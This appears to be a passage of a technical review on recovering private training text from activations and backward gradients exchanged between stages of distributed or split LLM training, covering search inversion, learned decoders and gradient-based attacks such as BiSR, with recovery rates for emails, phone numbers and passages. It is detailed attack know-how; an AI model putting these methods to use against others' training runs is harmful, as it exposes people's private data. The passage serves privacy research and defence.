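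*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) shows more precisely where such a search goes wrong. Its method works through GPT-2 Small's last-layer activations one position at a time, as SipIt does, but lets the adjustable vector settle before testing the real tokens closest to it. With 1,000 steps of adjustment and up to 2,000 candidates, the method recovered 66.9% of 10-token web prompts in full. With 2,000 steps and up to 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. On the same 100 prompts, SipIt recovered everything and was 27 to 47 times as fast.

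Most of the errors were near misses that a wider search could fix. In the 66.9% test, the method got about 12% of tokens wrong, and more than three-quarters of these were tokens that begin with a space, especially common words such as "the", "and" and "of". The embeddings of common words lie close together, so a small error is enough to select the wrong one. Names, numbers and technical terms are further apart, and the method recovered them almost perfectly. This is bad for privacy, because errors in common words don't hide sensitive information. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that a random password may be easier to recover than ordinary prose.

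They also found that an attacker can tell whether a recovery has worked without seeing the original text. Running the correct tokens through the model reproduces the recorded activations almost exactly. After a wrong token, the mismatch jumps and keeps growing, because every later guess builds on the mistake. By the end of a 10-token prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for successful ones, so a very small mismatch is close to proof that the recovered text is correct.

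### What the attacker needs during a training run

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that any system that transmits activations is in effect handling the user's text. Whether this holds for a training pipeline depends on how much of the traffic the attacker captures, how precise the captured activations are, how much computing power the attacker has, and above all which weights they have.

Complete traffic is the easiest requirement to meet, because SipIt needs an activation for every position and a pipeline boundary carries all of them. If one activation were missing, the attacker would have to test pairs of tokens at the next position, up to 2.5 billion combinations in GPT-2. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that uses only a single activation of 2,048 numbers. Its decoder is trained to write out the original prompt, but the paper presents the result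 as recovery of the prompt's meaning rather than its exact text.

Ordinary numerical precision also appears to be enough to tell texts apart. The models in which von Strauss found no collisions used bf16, a two-byte format common in large training runs. Rounding the activations to eight bits produced no collisions either. At four bits, 1,713 pairs of texts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding was crude, with a single scale for each layer, so a few extreme values could stretch the scale and erase differences among the rest. The test also compared only last-token activations. A pipeline sends the activations at every position, and two long texts that collide at the last token will usually differ at others.

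Computing time limits how much text an attacker can recover. Słowikowski and Majewski measured SipIt at 0.65 seconds per token on GPT-2 Small. At that speed, the 16.8 million tokens in a single step of the earlier Llama 3 405B example would take one graphics processor about four months, and running the attack on Llama 3 405B itself would be far slower. At the speed of the test on Llama-3.1-8B, a 1,000-token document would take about 15 hours. An attacker could save time by using a language model to suggest likely words first, or by attacking a boundary with only a few layers in front of it. Even with these savings, the attack is suited to reading selected documents rather than a whole training set.

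Checking for a known document takes much less computation than recovering unknown text. An attacker who suspects that a particular contract or web page is in the training data can run it through the front layers once and look for matching activations. Activations also depend on any earlier text in the sequence, so this works best when the document comes first.

Having the right weights is the hardest requirement. Dong and colleagues used the weights of Llama-3-8B to invert activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a later release with the same architecture. On the mental-health texts, F1 was 27.5, compared with 90.6 when the weights matched. When the target was a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on medical text, F1 was 32.1. Adjusting the attacker's copy beforehand to imitate the target raised these scores only to 30.8 and 43.4.

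The weights change at every training step, so an attacker's copy goes out of date unless they keep replacing it. An old copy produces slightly different activations from the current front layers, and the difference acts like an error in the recording. By the noise condition, SipIt will still choose the right token if this error is less than half the gap between candidates, measured with the attacker's weights. A copy from a few steps earlier could well meet that condition, since the weights would have changed far less than they do between two Llama releases. But none of these studies tested weights saved partway through a run, so they don't show how quickly an old copy stops working.

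Some attackers can get the front layers' weights more easily than others. When a company fine-tunes a public model and leaves the front layers unchanged, anyone can download weights that stay exact throughout the run. If the front layers do change, the public copy is exact at the first step and becomes less accurate as training continues. In a run from scratch, an outsider would have to steal the front layers repeatedly, and an intruder who can do that at the first site may be able to read the training text there directly. A participant in a later stage has only its own weights, although it could try to collect those of earlier stages. An attacker could also record the traffic in case the developer later publishes the model. The published weights will probably be close to those used in the final steps, when updates are usually smallest. Attackers who never get a close enough copy can instead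 train a model to translate activations into text.

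## Recovering training data with a learned inversion model

A learned inversion model is a neural network that takes activations as input and outputs the text that produced them. To train one, an attacker needs texts paired with their activations. Running texts through the victim's front layers would produce perfect pairs, but this attacker doesn't have those layers. If the victim is fine-tuning a public model, the public version works well as a substitute, but there is no obvious substitute if the victim is training from scratch.

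### Using the public model as a stand-in

In their study of fine-tuning on other people's machines, Dai and colleagues built what they call the activation inversion attack. The attacker runs one stage of the pipeline correctly and records the activations that arrive from the stage before. The attack has two steps:

1. The attacker downloads the public base model, runs public text through its front layers and saves the activation at every position. The base model serves as a shadow model, a stand-in for the victim's front layers, and needs no further training.
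2. The attacker trains a decoder on these pairs. The decoder is a language model without an embedding layer, so it takes activations where an ordinary model would take tokens. It outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the correct ones.

The attacker then feeds the activations recorded from the victim's run into the decoder.

This works only if the victim's front layers still behave much like the public ones. To check, Dai and colleagues ran the same texts through models before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was close to 1 in the early layers and stayed above 0.5 in the later ones. Fine-tuning changes each layer a little, and the changes probably add up with depth.

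A curious stage also receives activation gradients, but Dai and colleagues did not use them. The gradient attacks they considered search for a text whose weight gradients, computed with the whole model, match the leaked ones. A single stage has only its own part of the model and of those gradients, so it cannot run these attacks. Other attacks do use the backward signal.

A decoder also takes much less computation to run than a search. SipIt has to run many candidates through the front layers for every token, whereas a trained decoder processes each document once. Dai and colleagues' main decoders had 12 layers. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so running such a decoder on the traffic of a 32-layer model takes roughly an eighth of the computation of training. A participant could therefore translate everything it received instead of a few selected documents.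 However, the attacker can't easily confirm the result, because even the correct text won't exactly reproduce the recorded activations when run through the public copy.

### What the attack recovered

Dai and colleagues tested GPT2-XL, Bloom-7B1 and LLaMA3-8B, which have 48, 30 and 32 layers. They divided each model into six stages and made the third the attacker, so about a third of the layers came before the boundary. They trained the decoders on Wikipedia text and fine-tuned the victim models on scientific papers, two general text collections and a set of invented personal records. They fine-tuned for five epochs, or passes through the data, to make the victims overfit and so move as far as possible from their public versions.

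The decoders recovered most of the words. ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in individual words on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.80 to 0.98. Scores were lowest on the personal records, at 0.84 for GPT2-XL and 0.80 for the other two models.

Dai and colleagues counted a personal detail as recovered if all its letters and digits were correct and in order, ignoring spaces and punctuation.

| Detail | GPT2-XL | Bloom-7B1 | LLaMA3-8B |
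|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 55% | 62% | 42% |
| Phone number | 25% | 42% | 16% |
| Home address | 56% | 57% | 41% |
| Birthday | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 32-digit identifier (UUID) | 17% | 4% | 10% |

The paper's introduction credits the 62% for emails to GPT2-XL, but its results give that figure to Bloom-7B1.

Many of the failures were near misses. In long strings such as phone numbers, the decoders typically got more than 80% of the characters right, and one recovered fax number had only two wrong digits. Słowikowski and Majewski's search, by contrast, mostly confused common words. The decoders had the most trouble with long random strings, perhaps because Wikipedia contains few of them. If so, an attacker who trained the decoder on invented records containing such strings might do considerably better.

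Dai and colleagues also tried to extract the same details by prompting the fine-tuned models. The models produced the right email address at most 18% of the time and the right phone number at most 1% of the time, even when the prompt included the rest of the person's record. The traffic exposed details that the models had not memorised, or at least did not reproduce. A developer who tests only the finished model for memorised data would miss this leak.

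Recovery declined as the attacker moved to later layers, as did the similarity between the public and fine-tuned activations. Dai and colleagues measured recovery with perplexity, which is higher when the decoder is less certain of the correct tokens. Perplexity was between 1.65 and 15.45 at the third stage. It was higher at layers where the similarity had dropped below 0.6, but still under 40, and they judged that an attacker could still work out part of the text. Results differed little across victim models from 355 million to 7.1 billion weights.

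The decoder's architecture mattered far more. Against LLaMA3-8B, a six-layer decoder with the victim's architecture had a perplexity between 2 and 13 on the private data. Decoders built like Mistral and Qwen2.5 had perplexities between 135 and 2,016, too high to be useful. Yet all three did well on the Wikipedia examples, with perplexities below 3. The mismatched decoders had learned to translate the public model's activations, but could not do the same with new kinds of text and slightly altered activations. The reason is unclear, especially as Mistral's layers are built almost exactly like Llama's. In practice, a participant can usually avoid the problem by copying the architecture of its own layers.

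### Combining a decoder with an approximate copy

A decoder doesn't have to resemble the victim model. Politis and Pappas fitted a linear map on the public front layers to estimate a token's embedding from its activation, then picked the token with the nearest embedding. On GPT-2 split after its sixth layer, this recovered 63% of the tokens in Wikipedia text and 65% in source code. Always guessing the most common token would have recovered 3% and 20%, respectively. The linear map also recovered every token of some invented clinical notes, but these followed fixed templates, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on real medical records.

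The linear map works much better when used to suggest candidate tokens. In their main experiment, Politis and Pappas fitted it on 1,024 examples (32 public passages of 32 tokens each) and fine-tuned GPT-2 on 128 private passages. The attacker uses the map to list 32 likely tokens for each position, then runs the candidates through its copy of the front layers and keeps the two partial texts whose activations are closest to the recorded ones.

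| Boundary | Attacker's copy of the front layers | Tokens recovered | Passages recovered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 3 | Public | 97.4% | 43.1% |
| After layer 3 | Exact | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| After layer 6 | Public | 94.2% | 13.7% |
| After layer 6 | Exact | 94.8% | 20.2% |

Having the exact weights raised the share of tokens recovered by less than one percentage point. But 128 short passages probably changed the weights only slightly, so this test was close to the easiest case for the attacker. Dong and colleagues' search did far worse when it used public weights against a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B.

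An attacker can also estimate how the weights have changed while recovering the text. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, tested this in a setting where participants run a trained model together, each hosting some of its layers. Users often customise a public model with LoRA, which trains small extra matrices alongside the unchanged original weights. The attacker knows the original weights but not the extra matrices in earlier stages.

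The attack first treats those matrices as zero and estimates the text. It then holds the text fixed and adjusts the matrices to reproduce the recorded activations more closely. It repeats both steps for five rounds. To recover the text, it first searches for suitable embeddings, with a penalty for distance from the embeddings of real tokens. At each position, it then tests the ten nearest tokens and ten likely tokens predicted by a separate language model. The language model's predictions help recover common words such as "of".

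The main tests used airline reviews as prompts. With all the weights known, the attack recovered 88.4% of tokens from Llama-65B after 60 layers and 92.0% after 20. With the LoRA matrices unknown, it recovered 85.4% from a fine-tuned 65-billion-parameter model and about 90% from two 30-billion-parameter ones. It recovered only 66% of names and other key terms after 60 layers of Llama-65B, because these often span several tokens and count only if every token is right. Newer methods do slightly better when the weights are known. In a comparison in *What Does the Server See?* (2026), ActInv scored 99.5 for reconstruction and took 7.2 minutes per sample, while Qu and colleagues' attack scored 98.5 and took 9.6 minutes.

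Qu and colleagues also tried two existing attacks based on trained decoders, which recovered only 23% and 15% of tokens. Those two decoders receive information from the activations only at the start, then write out the text one token at a time, so their output drifts away from the original as it gets longer. The decoder in Dai and colleagues' activation inversion attack receives an activation for every token, so the low recovery rates don't contradict that attack's results.

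These results should carry over to LoRA fine-tuning as long as the LoRA matrices remain small. The matrices change only slightly at each training step, and the attacker could start each new estimate from its previous one. The results are much weaker evidence about training that changes every weight in the model.

### When the attacker has no copy

A participant with none of the front layers' weights can still use a learned inversion model if it can send text through those layers. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) studied an attacker that hosts a later stage of a shared model and also uses the service as an ordinary customer. The attacker collects pairs of prompts and activations by submitting its own prompts and observing the activations that reach its stage.

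The method works because an activation depends mainly on its own token. Luo and colleagues compared "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence with "cat" in place of "dog". After the first layer, the activations differed far more at the changed word than at any later position. Activations of the same token therefore form clusters. The method can recover text by assigning each activation to a cluster, and a mistake at one position hardly affects the next.

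With unlimited queries, the attack recovered more than 90% of the text in most tests on models including Llama-3.2 and Phi-3.5, even when the attacker's practice texts came from a different source than the victim's. With few queries and no practice texts, accuracy was usually above 50%. The clusters were clearest in the early layers, so a boundary near the start of the model is the most exposed.

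Training is different because the developer chooses the text, not the attacker, but some attackers will know part of it. Politis and Pappas define an attacker who has activations for known tokens, having either chosen the text or learned it from another source. In a large training run, that could be someone who recognises public web pages in the data or who published pages for the developer's crawler to collect.

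### Pretraining from scratch

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to recover text from boundary traffic while a model was being pretrained from scratch. Dai and colleagues write broadly about decentralised training, but they attack models that were already trained and that they then fine-tune. Politis and Pappas also start from an already trained model, and Liu and colleagues survey split learning only for fine-tuning. Avraham and colleagues describe a run that started from scratch, but they study how to make such training work.

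The attacks described so far fail without some link to the victim's weights. An attacker could train a shadow model with the same architecture on similar text, but two models that start from different random weights end up representing the same token with different vectors. A decoder trained on the shadow model's activations would not work on the victim's unless the attacker first learned how to convert one set of vectors into the other.

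A linear map can capture part of the relationship between different models' activations. *SharedSAE* (2026) compared the activations of several fully trained language models. Individual dimensions matched very poorly between models, with a typical correlation of 0.14. A linear map that combines all the dimensions, fitted on 1.7 million positions, explained 61% of the variation on average. That could be enough to identify many tokens, but *SharedSAE* did not test this.

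*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. It fitted linear maps between models on about 1.55 million pairs of activations, and these worked only near the final layers. The test was whether the second model could answer exam questions from the converted activations, so activations from early layers might fail it and still reveal the input tokens. But the result suggests that a simple conversion may not exist at a boundary deep inside the model.

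Both studies also fitted their maps on text that had gone through both models. To do the same, someone attacking a secret run would need some known training text, though the amount may be small. Politis and Pappas used 1,024 known tokens to fit their linear decoder for GPT-2, whose activations have 768 values. In the same proportion, a model as wide as Llama 3 405B would require about 22,000 known tokens, or 0.13% of a single step in the earlier example. Training data usually contain far more public text than that.

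This estimate is optimistic for the attacker in two ways. The GPT-2 attacker had the model's embeddings, so it could identify tokens that did not appear among its examples. On a secret run the embeddings are secret too, and 22,000 tokens of text would contain only a small part of the vocabulary. The attacker could fit the map to a public model's embeddings instead, but nobody has tested how well this would work. The GPT-2 attacker also used a copy of the front layers to check its guesses. Without one, accuracy would probably be no better than the 63% that the linear map alone achieved on Wikipedia text.

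The attacker must also work out which activations belong to the known text. This is straightforward if the developer has published the code, the public part of the data and the random seed that sets the data's order. Otherwise, the attacker might be able to use repetition. The weights don't change within a step, so sequences that start with the same tokens have the same activations at those positions, apart from rounding. An attacker could match the most frequent activations to the most common openings, as codebreakers do with simple substitution ciphers. Luo and colleagues' clusters suggest that something similar could work at other positions in early layers. This is speculation, and it would help most with common words, which are rarely the secret part.

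### Aligning two models with few or no pairs

Research on text embeddings offers some evidence of how few known texts an attacker needs. An embedding here is a single vector that an encoder, a separate kind of model, produces for a whole sentence or document. Companies store these vectors for search, and researchers have tried for several years to turn them back into text. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) used 8,000 leaked documents from each dataset, with their embeddings, to build an imitation of the victim's encoder.

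*ALGEN* (2025) needs fewer leaked pairs. It trains a text generator on the attacker's own embeddings, then fits a linear map from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest matching sequence of words, was about 10 out of 100 with one leaked pair and 45.75 with 1,000. The generator scored only 54.16 even on the attacker's own embeddings, so with 1,000 pairs, most of the remaining errors came from the generator rather than the linear map.

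*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) uses the attacker's own encoder to train, in advance, a model that corrects rough drafts of the recovered text. This model works even with encoders that did not exist when the attacker trained it. That would be useful against a model still in training, but the attack has to produce the rough drafts first. According to a review in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every reconstruction attack it lists requires either access to the encoder or leaked pairs.

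*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate between two encoders without paired embeddings by matching the overall arrangement of their embeddings. A standard inversion method could then extract some of the original text from the translated embeddings. The translations also allowed attribute inference, which means working out facts about a text without recovering its wording. In medical records, they preserved the meaning of disease names absent from vec2vec's training data.

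An attacker with a poor conversion may find it more realistic to infer attributes than to recover the exact text. Qu and colleagues think attribute inference is of limited use on long prompts, since a prompt may mention several places or people and the attacker can't tell which answer applies. But a pipeline sends a separate activation for each token, which should make it easier to connect an attribute to a particular passage.

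The same feature would give an attacker who adapted vec2vec far more data than one embedding per document. But vec2vec aligns finished encoders, whose vectors are stable. At a training boundary the vectors change at every step, and if they change faster than the attacker can learn an alignment, the alignment will always be out of date.

Some developers may deliberately make the vectors change even faster. To stop participants from assembling the full model, Long and colleagues have neighbouring stages regularly multiply the activations between them by a new random matrix and adjust their weights to compensate. Each change would also make an existing decoder useless, but an attacker with enough fresh known text could refit a linear decoder to account for it.

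A small experiment could show how long a decoder keeps working as the model trains. Researchers could train GPT-2 from scratch, record the traffic at several points, and fit a decoder at each point on the same number of known tokens. They could then count the training steps until each decoder stops working. Decoders fitted early would probably fail soonest, because the model is changing quickly then. Near the end of training, when updates are small, a decoder might last for thousands of steps.

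## What the backward signals add

An activation depends on its own token and the text before it. The gradient that returns for the same position also depends on the next token, because the loss compares the model's prediction with that token. An observer who records both directions therefore has two clues about almost every token: its own activation and the gradient from the position before it. The second clue exists only during training, since, as *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) points out, there is no loss to send back when people use a finished model.

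### What an activation gradient contains

The formula is simplest at the last hidden state, h, the vector from which the model predicts the next token. The output layer has a vector u_v of d numbers for each token v in the vocabulary. Leaving aside a final normalisation step, the model gives each token the score z_v = u_v · h and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

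If the true next token is t, the loss is L = −log p_t. Its derivative with respect to each score is

∂L/∂z_v = p_v − 1 for the true token, and p_v for every other token

The chain rule multiplies each of these derivatives by the matching output vector and adds the results:

∂L/∂h = Σ_v p_v u_v − u_t

The first term is the average output vector, weighted by the model's predictions. The second is the vector of the token that actually came next. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a weighted sum of token vectors in which only the true token has a negative weight, p_t − 1. The other tokens' weights add up to 1 − p_t, which equals the true token's weight in magnitude.

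Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and each vector has two numbers.

| Token | Output vector | Predicted probability | Gradient if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.2 | (−1.1, 0.2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (−0.1, −0.8) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | 0.3 | (0.9, 1.2) |

The weighted average of the output vectors is (−0.1, 0.2). If token 2 is the true one, the gradient is (−0.1, 0.2) − (0, 1) = (−0.1, −0.8). An attacker who knows the output vectors can flip the gradient's sign to get (0.1, 0.8) and take its dot product with each of them. This gives 0.1, 0.8 and −0.9, so token 2 is the best match. An attacker who also has h can compute the probabilities, and from them the weighted average. Subtracting the gradient from that average gives (−0.1, 0.2) − (−0.1, −0.8) = (0, 1), which is exactly token 2's vector.

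The gradient gets smaller as predictions improve. If the model had given the three tokens probabilities of 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03, the gradient would have been (−0.01, −0.08), a tenth of the size but in the same direction. An attacker could therefore still identify the token, unless noise or rounding obscured the gradient. Tokens that the model predicted badly produce the strongest signals, and these are often names, numbers and other details specific to one document. Predictable words produce the weakest signals, but an attacker can often guess them from context.

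In a real model, the output layer also compresses the signal. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 computes 128,256 scores per position from a hidden state of only 8,192 values. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) measured this compression in GPT-2, Llama 3 and three other model families, and found that it removes 95 to 99% of the gradient's length. The paper was about inefficient training, but the figure could also suggest that too little of the gradient survives to identify the token.

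The clue to the true token survives the compression. When Godey and Artzi translated the surviving part of the signal back into vocabulary scores for Llama-3.1-70B, the true token still had a negative value on average, and much of the noise fell on tokens that the model had considered unlikely. They did not try to recover text, so their result doesn't show how often an attacker could read the clue. The compression was nearly constant across checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which gives no reason to expect the clue to disappear at some stage of training.

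### The journey back to an earlier boundary

A pipeline boundary usually has many layers after it, and the gradient must pass back through all of them. The steps inside a layer add their results to the activation they receive, so each has the form y = x + F(x). The gradient on the input side is then

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂y + Jᵀ · ∂L/∂y

where J is the Jacobian of F, the table of derivatives of each of its outputs with respect to each of its inputs. The first term passes the signal back unchanged. The second adds a transformed version of it, and these additions build up with every layer.

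Attention also mixes positions. Changing the activation at position i can change the prediction there and at every later position, so the gradient at the boundary is

g_i = Σ_{j ≥ i} J_{ji}ᵀ · e_j

Here e_j is the gradient at the last hidden state for position j, and J_{ji} describes how that state responds to the activation at position i. The activations at a boundary carry information about earlier text, while the gradients carry information about later text. The term with j = i contains the information about the next token, which the other terms partly obscure.

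Katz and colleagues tested how far back through the layers the true token can still be read from the gradient. They gave GPT-2 and Llama2-7B short prompts with new endings, such as "Paris" for "Obama grew up in", and converted the gradient at each layer into vocabulary scores. Because the gradient points away from the true token, they looked for the token with the lowest score. In GPT-2 Small, this was "Paris" or a related word in most layers. In GPT-2 XL, the true token consistently scored near the bottom at the prompt's last position, although gradients in the first few layers were generally harder to read.

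They took these gradients at the output of each layer's feed-forward step. The layer adds that output directly to the activation, so the same gradient would cross a boundary placed after the layer. But the test was easier than reading ordinary training traffic. The loss came from a single position, so no later tokens interfered, and the model would not have predicted the endings, which makes the gradients large.

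### From leaked labels to leaked text

Researchers first studied this leak in classifiers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, consider a media platform and an advertiser that jointly train a model to predict which users will buy a product. The platform runs the front layers. The advertiser runs the rest and wants to keep the purchase records private. For each user, the platform receives the gradient

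g = (p − y) · ∇s

where p is the predicted probability of a purchase, y is 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else, and ∇s is the derivative of the model's score with respect to the user's activation.

The size of g helps identify buyers because purchases are rare and hard to predict, so p is usually further from y for buyers. Li and colleagues ranked users by gradient size and measured how well the ranking separated buyers from everyone else, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored above 0.9 at every point they checked in the first 500 training steps. Gradient direction was even more revealing because p − y is negative for buyers and positive for everyone else, so the two groups' gradients point in roughly opposite directions. Using the gradient of one known buyer as a reference, they separated the groups perfectly. Without a known buyer, the platform could assume that the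 smaller group was the buyers.

A language model has tens of thousands of possible labels instead of two, so the sign alone no longer identifies the label. The direction of the vector still can, and the labels are the text itself. This weakens the protection that U-shaped split learning gives the labels, which the data owner keeps and uses to compute the loss. In the steps Liu and colleagues describe, the owner then sends the server the gradient at the second boundary, which includes a vector computed from each label, so that the server can continue the backward pass.

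### Matching activations and gradients together

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, turned this weakness into an attack called BiSR. The attacker is the server in U-shaped fine-tuning, and a middle stage of a pipeline is in the same position. In the main tests on LLaMA2-7B, the client ran the first six layers and the last five, and the server ran the 21 in between. The attacker knows the public versions of the client's layers but not the fine-tuned ones. It works in three steps:

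1. A small decoder, trained on activations from the public front layers, produces a draft of the text.
2. The attacker passes its own stage's output through the public last layers, guesses the labels and computes the gradient that they would produce. Starting from the draft, it adjusts the guess until this gradient is close to the one it received.
3. The attacker turns the improved draft into embeddings and adjusts them until the public front layers reproduce the recorded activations.

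The labels are the input text shifted by one position, so the attacker can start the third step from the result of the second. Each position has its own gradient, so the attacker also knows the word order, which an attacker who has only weight gradients often has to work out separately.

Qin and colleagues attacked the traffic while fine-tuning was under way, over up to 600 steps. The scores are ROUGE-L, out of 100.

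| Private data (LLaMA2-7B) | Decoder only | Decoder and gradients | Decoder and activation matching | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code instructions | 65.1 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 92.6 |
| Practical questions | 82.8 | 89.3 | 92.3 | 95.8 |
| Maths problems | 85.4 | 90.8 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| News articles | 95.7 | 96.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Wikipedia | 95.9 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

Comparing the last two columns gives the fairest estimate of what the gradients add, because the attacker has the activations in both. The gradients added 5.7 points on code, which the decoder handled worst because it was trained on news articles, and less than one point on news and Wikipedia. On GPT2-large, they changed the score by less than 0.4 points on every data set.

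The gradients were also useful without the decoder or the front layers. TAG, an older gradient-matching method adapted to this setting, scored between 74 and 85 on the five data sets, including 84.9 on code, well above the decoder. These gradients had passed back through only five layers, so they were still close to their source.

An attacker can get some idea of the next token from the server's output alone, by running it through the public last layers to see what the model predicts. Gu and colleagues recover a finished model's replies this way, which works because the model wrote them. A model in training did not write its training text and often predicts it wrongly. The attacker can use the gradient to see how the prediction differed from the real token.

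Gradients are more useful to an attacker when the activations are noisy. In one test, the client added noise to the activations it sent. At the lowest noise level, a decoder trained to expect noise scored 55.1, and the gradient step raised the score to 76.3. Then trying to match the noisy activations lowered it to 67.9. A developer who protects only the forward traffic may therefore leave the attacker with the gradients as a good second source of information.

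The attack also tolerated differences between the public and private layers. When Qin and colleagues had the client train its layers on code for up to 24,000 steps before the attack, the score with the decoder and gradients stayed between 88 and 90. It was 89.4 against Vicuna, a separately released model based on LLaMA2. All of this evidence concerns fine-tuning, where the attacker starts with a fairly good copy of the private layers.

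Larger batches reduced recovery by the methods that search for a match. Qin and colleagues attribute this to gradient averaging, but that explanation fits weight gradients better. As Li and colleagues note, activation gradients belong to individual examples, and the sender can't average them without breaking the training of the front layers. An attack that used only activations also performed worse with larger batches. The more likely cause is that the search had to fit more text at once. An attacker could avoid this by working on each sequence separately.

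### How much gradients add to a strong attack

BiSR shows that gradients can help, but its full version also does more searching than the versions it is compared with. Politis and Pappas removed that difference in their experiment on GPT-2. Their activation-only attacker, described earlier, has a list of 32 likely tokens for each position. The joint attacker keeps the best 16 and replaces the other 16 with tokens suggested by the gradient at the previous position. Both attackers test the same number of candidates and use the activations to choose among them.

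The joint attacker turns a gradient into suggestions by comparing it with the model's token embeddings. This suits GPT-2, whose input embeddings and output layer share the same vectors, so a copy of the front layers includes the output vectors. Many larger models have separate input and output tables, so an observer would also need the output table.

The attackers had to reconstruct 256 passages of 32 tokens each that were not in the training data for either the model or the attack. Politis and Pappas repeated the test on ten separately fine-tuned models, running the attack twice on each.

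| Boundary | Attacker's copy of the front layers | Tokens, activations only | Tokens, with gradients | Whole passages, activations only | Whole passages, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 3 | Public | 97.39% | 98.29% | 43.13% | 55.51% |
| After layer 3 | Exact | 97.81% | 98.72% | 51.41% | 66.13% |
| After layer 6 | Public | 94.20% | 97.38% | 13.71% | 37.77% |
| After layer 6 | Exact | 94.81% | 98.27% | 20.23% | 58.55% |

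The main comparison, chosen in advance, was at layer 6 with the public copy. Adding gradients raised token recovery by 3.17 percentage points (95% interval 2.72 to 3.64) and corrected about 55% of the tokens that the activation-only attacker got wrong. Gradients also helped more than a longer list of candidates. The joint attacker recovered 96.8% of tokens with eight candidates per position, while the activation-only attacker recovered 94.2% with 32.

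Two controls confirm that the improvement came from the content of the gradients. The joint attacker recovered 93.91% of tokens when it received the gradient of a different passage, and 93.89% when random tokens filled the gradient's half of the list. Both results are slightly below the activation-only score, presumably because useless suggestions displaced some good ones.

An attacker that used only the gradients did much worse, recovering 50.0% of tokens at layer 6 and 24.0% at layer 3. Activations, by contrast, are easier to invert near the input, so the two signals partly make up for each other's weaknesses. With the public copy, moving the boundary from layer 3 to layer 6 lowered token recovery by 3.2 points for the activation-only attacker but by only 0.9 points for the joint attacker. A developer who puts the boundary deeper to hide the text also brings it closer to the loss, where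 the gradients are clearer.

The gradients did not need to be precise. Politis and Pappas degraded the attacker's copy of them without changing the ones used in training.

| Gradient that the attacker sees (layer 6, public copy) | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| True gradient | 97.38% |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 97.33% |
| Noise one-tenth as large as the gradient | 97.31% |
| Noise as large as the gradient | 96.83% |
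| Rounded to 4 bits | 96.38% |
| No gradient | 94.20% |

Noise as large as the gradient removed only about a sixth of the benefit. Random noise spreads over all 768 values, so typically only about 4% of its length lies along any one token's vector, and the right token only has to appear in a list of 16. These figures describe an eavesdropper with a poor recording. They don't cover training on rounded or noisy gradients, which also changes the model.

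### Why three points per token nearly triple the exact copies

A passage counts as recovered only if all 32 tokens are right. If every token had the same independent chance of being right, the share of perfect passages would be that chance raised to the power of 32:

- 0.9420³² ≈ 0.148 without the gradients;
- 0.9738³² ≈ 0.428 with them.

The measured shares, 13.71% and 37.77%, are close to this. The average passage had 1.9 wrong tokens without the gradients and 0.8 with them, which means many passages went from one or two to none.

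The errors varied by position, however. No earlier position has a gradient that could point to the first token, and both attackers got that token wrong in nearly half of the passages. In about a third of those cases, the only mistake was a leading space. At the other 31 positions, the gradients cut the average number of errors per passage from about 1.4 to 0.4. Among passages with the correct first token, the attacker recovered 26% in full without the gradients and 70% with them. Those two percentages may be a better guide to a real run, because training sequences often begin with a standard start marker that an attacker wouldn't have to guess.

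The near-tripling applies only to passages of this length. At the same error rates, a recovered copy of a 1,000-token document would contain about 45 mistakes without the gradients and 12 with them, so neither attacker would be likely to recover it perfectly. A reader would still understand almost all of either copy. Exact recovery matters most for short strings such as passwords, account numbers and lines of code, where a single wrong token can make the result useless.

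An attacker with a better copy of the weights may not need the gradients. With the exact copy at layer 3, Politis and Pappas recovered 98.89% of tokens with their version of SipIt, which uses only activations, compared with 98.72% for the joint attacker. The gradients add most when the activations are hard to invert because the boundary is deep, the attacker's copy is imperfect or the forward traffic is noisy.

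### Large runs and repeated observations

The GPT-2 experiment used a small model and short passages, with at most nine layers between the boundary and the loss. BiSR extends the evidence to a seven-billion-parameter model, but its gradients passed through only five layers. Nobody appears to have measured how much text the gradients reveal at a boundary in the middle of a model with 80 or more layers. The signal there could be much weaker than in GPT-2, but it could also be easier to separate from the noise because larger models have wider activations.

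Politis and Pappas also attacked a fixed, finished model and used one set of gradients per passage, whereas a real observer could collect gradients for weeks. Their earlier study, *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (2026), found that gradients of exactly zero gave away the decoy rows. It lists attacks that combine traffic from many steps among those it did not measure. Such attacks could matter in fine-tuning, where developers often go through the same data several times. Each pass would give the observer another gradient for the same token, from slightly different weights, and combining these gradients would tend to cancel out mistakes that varied between passes.

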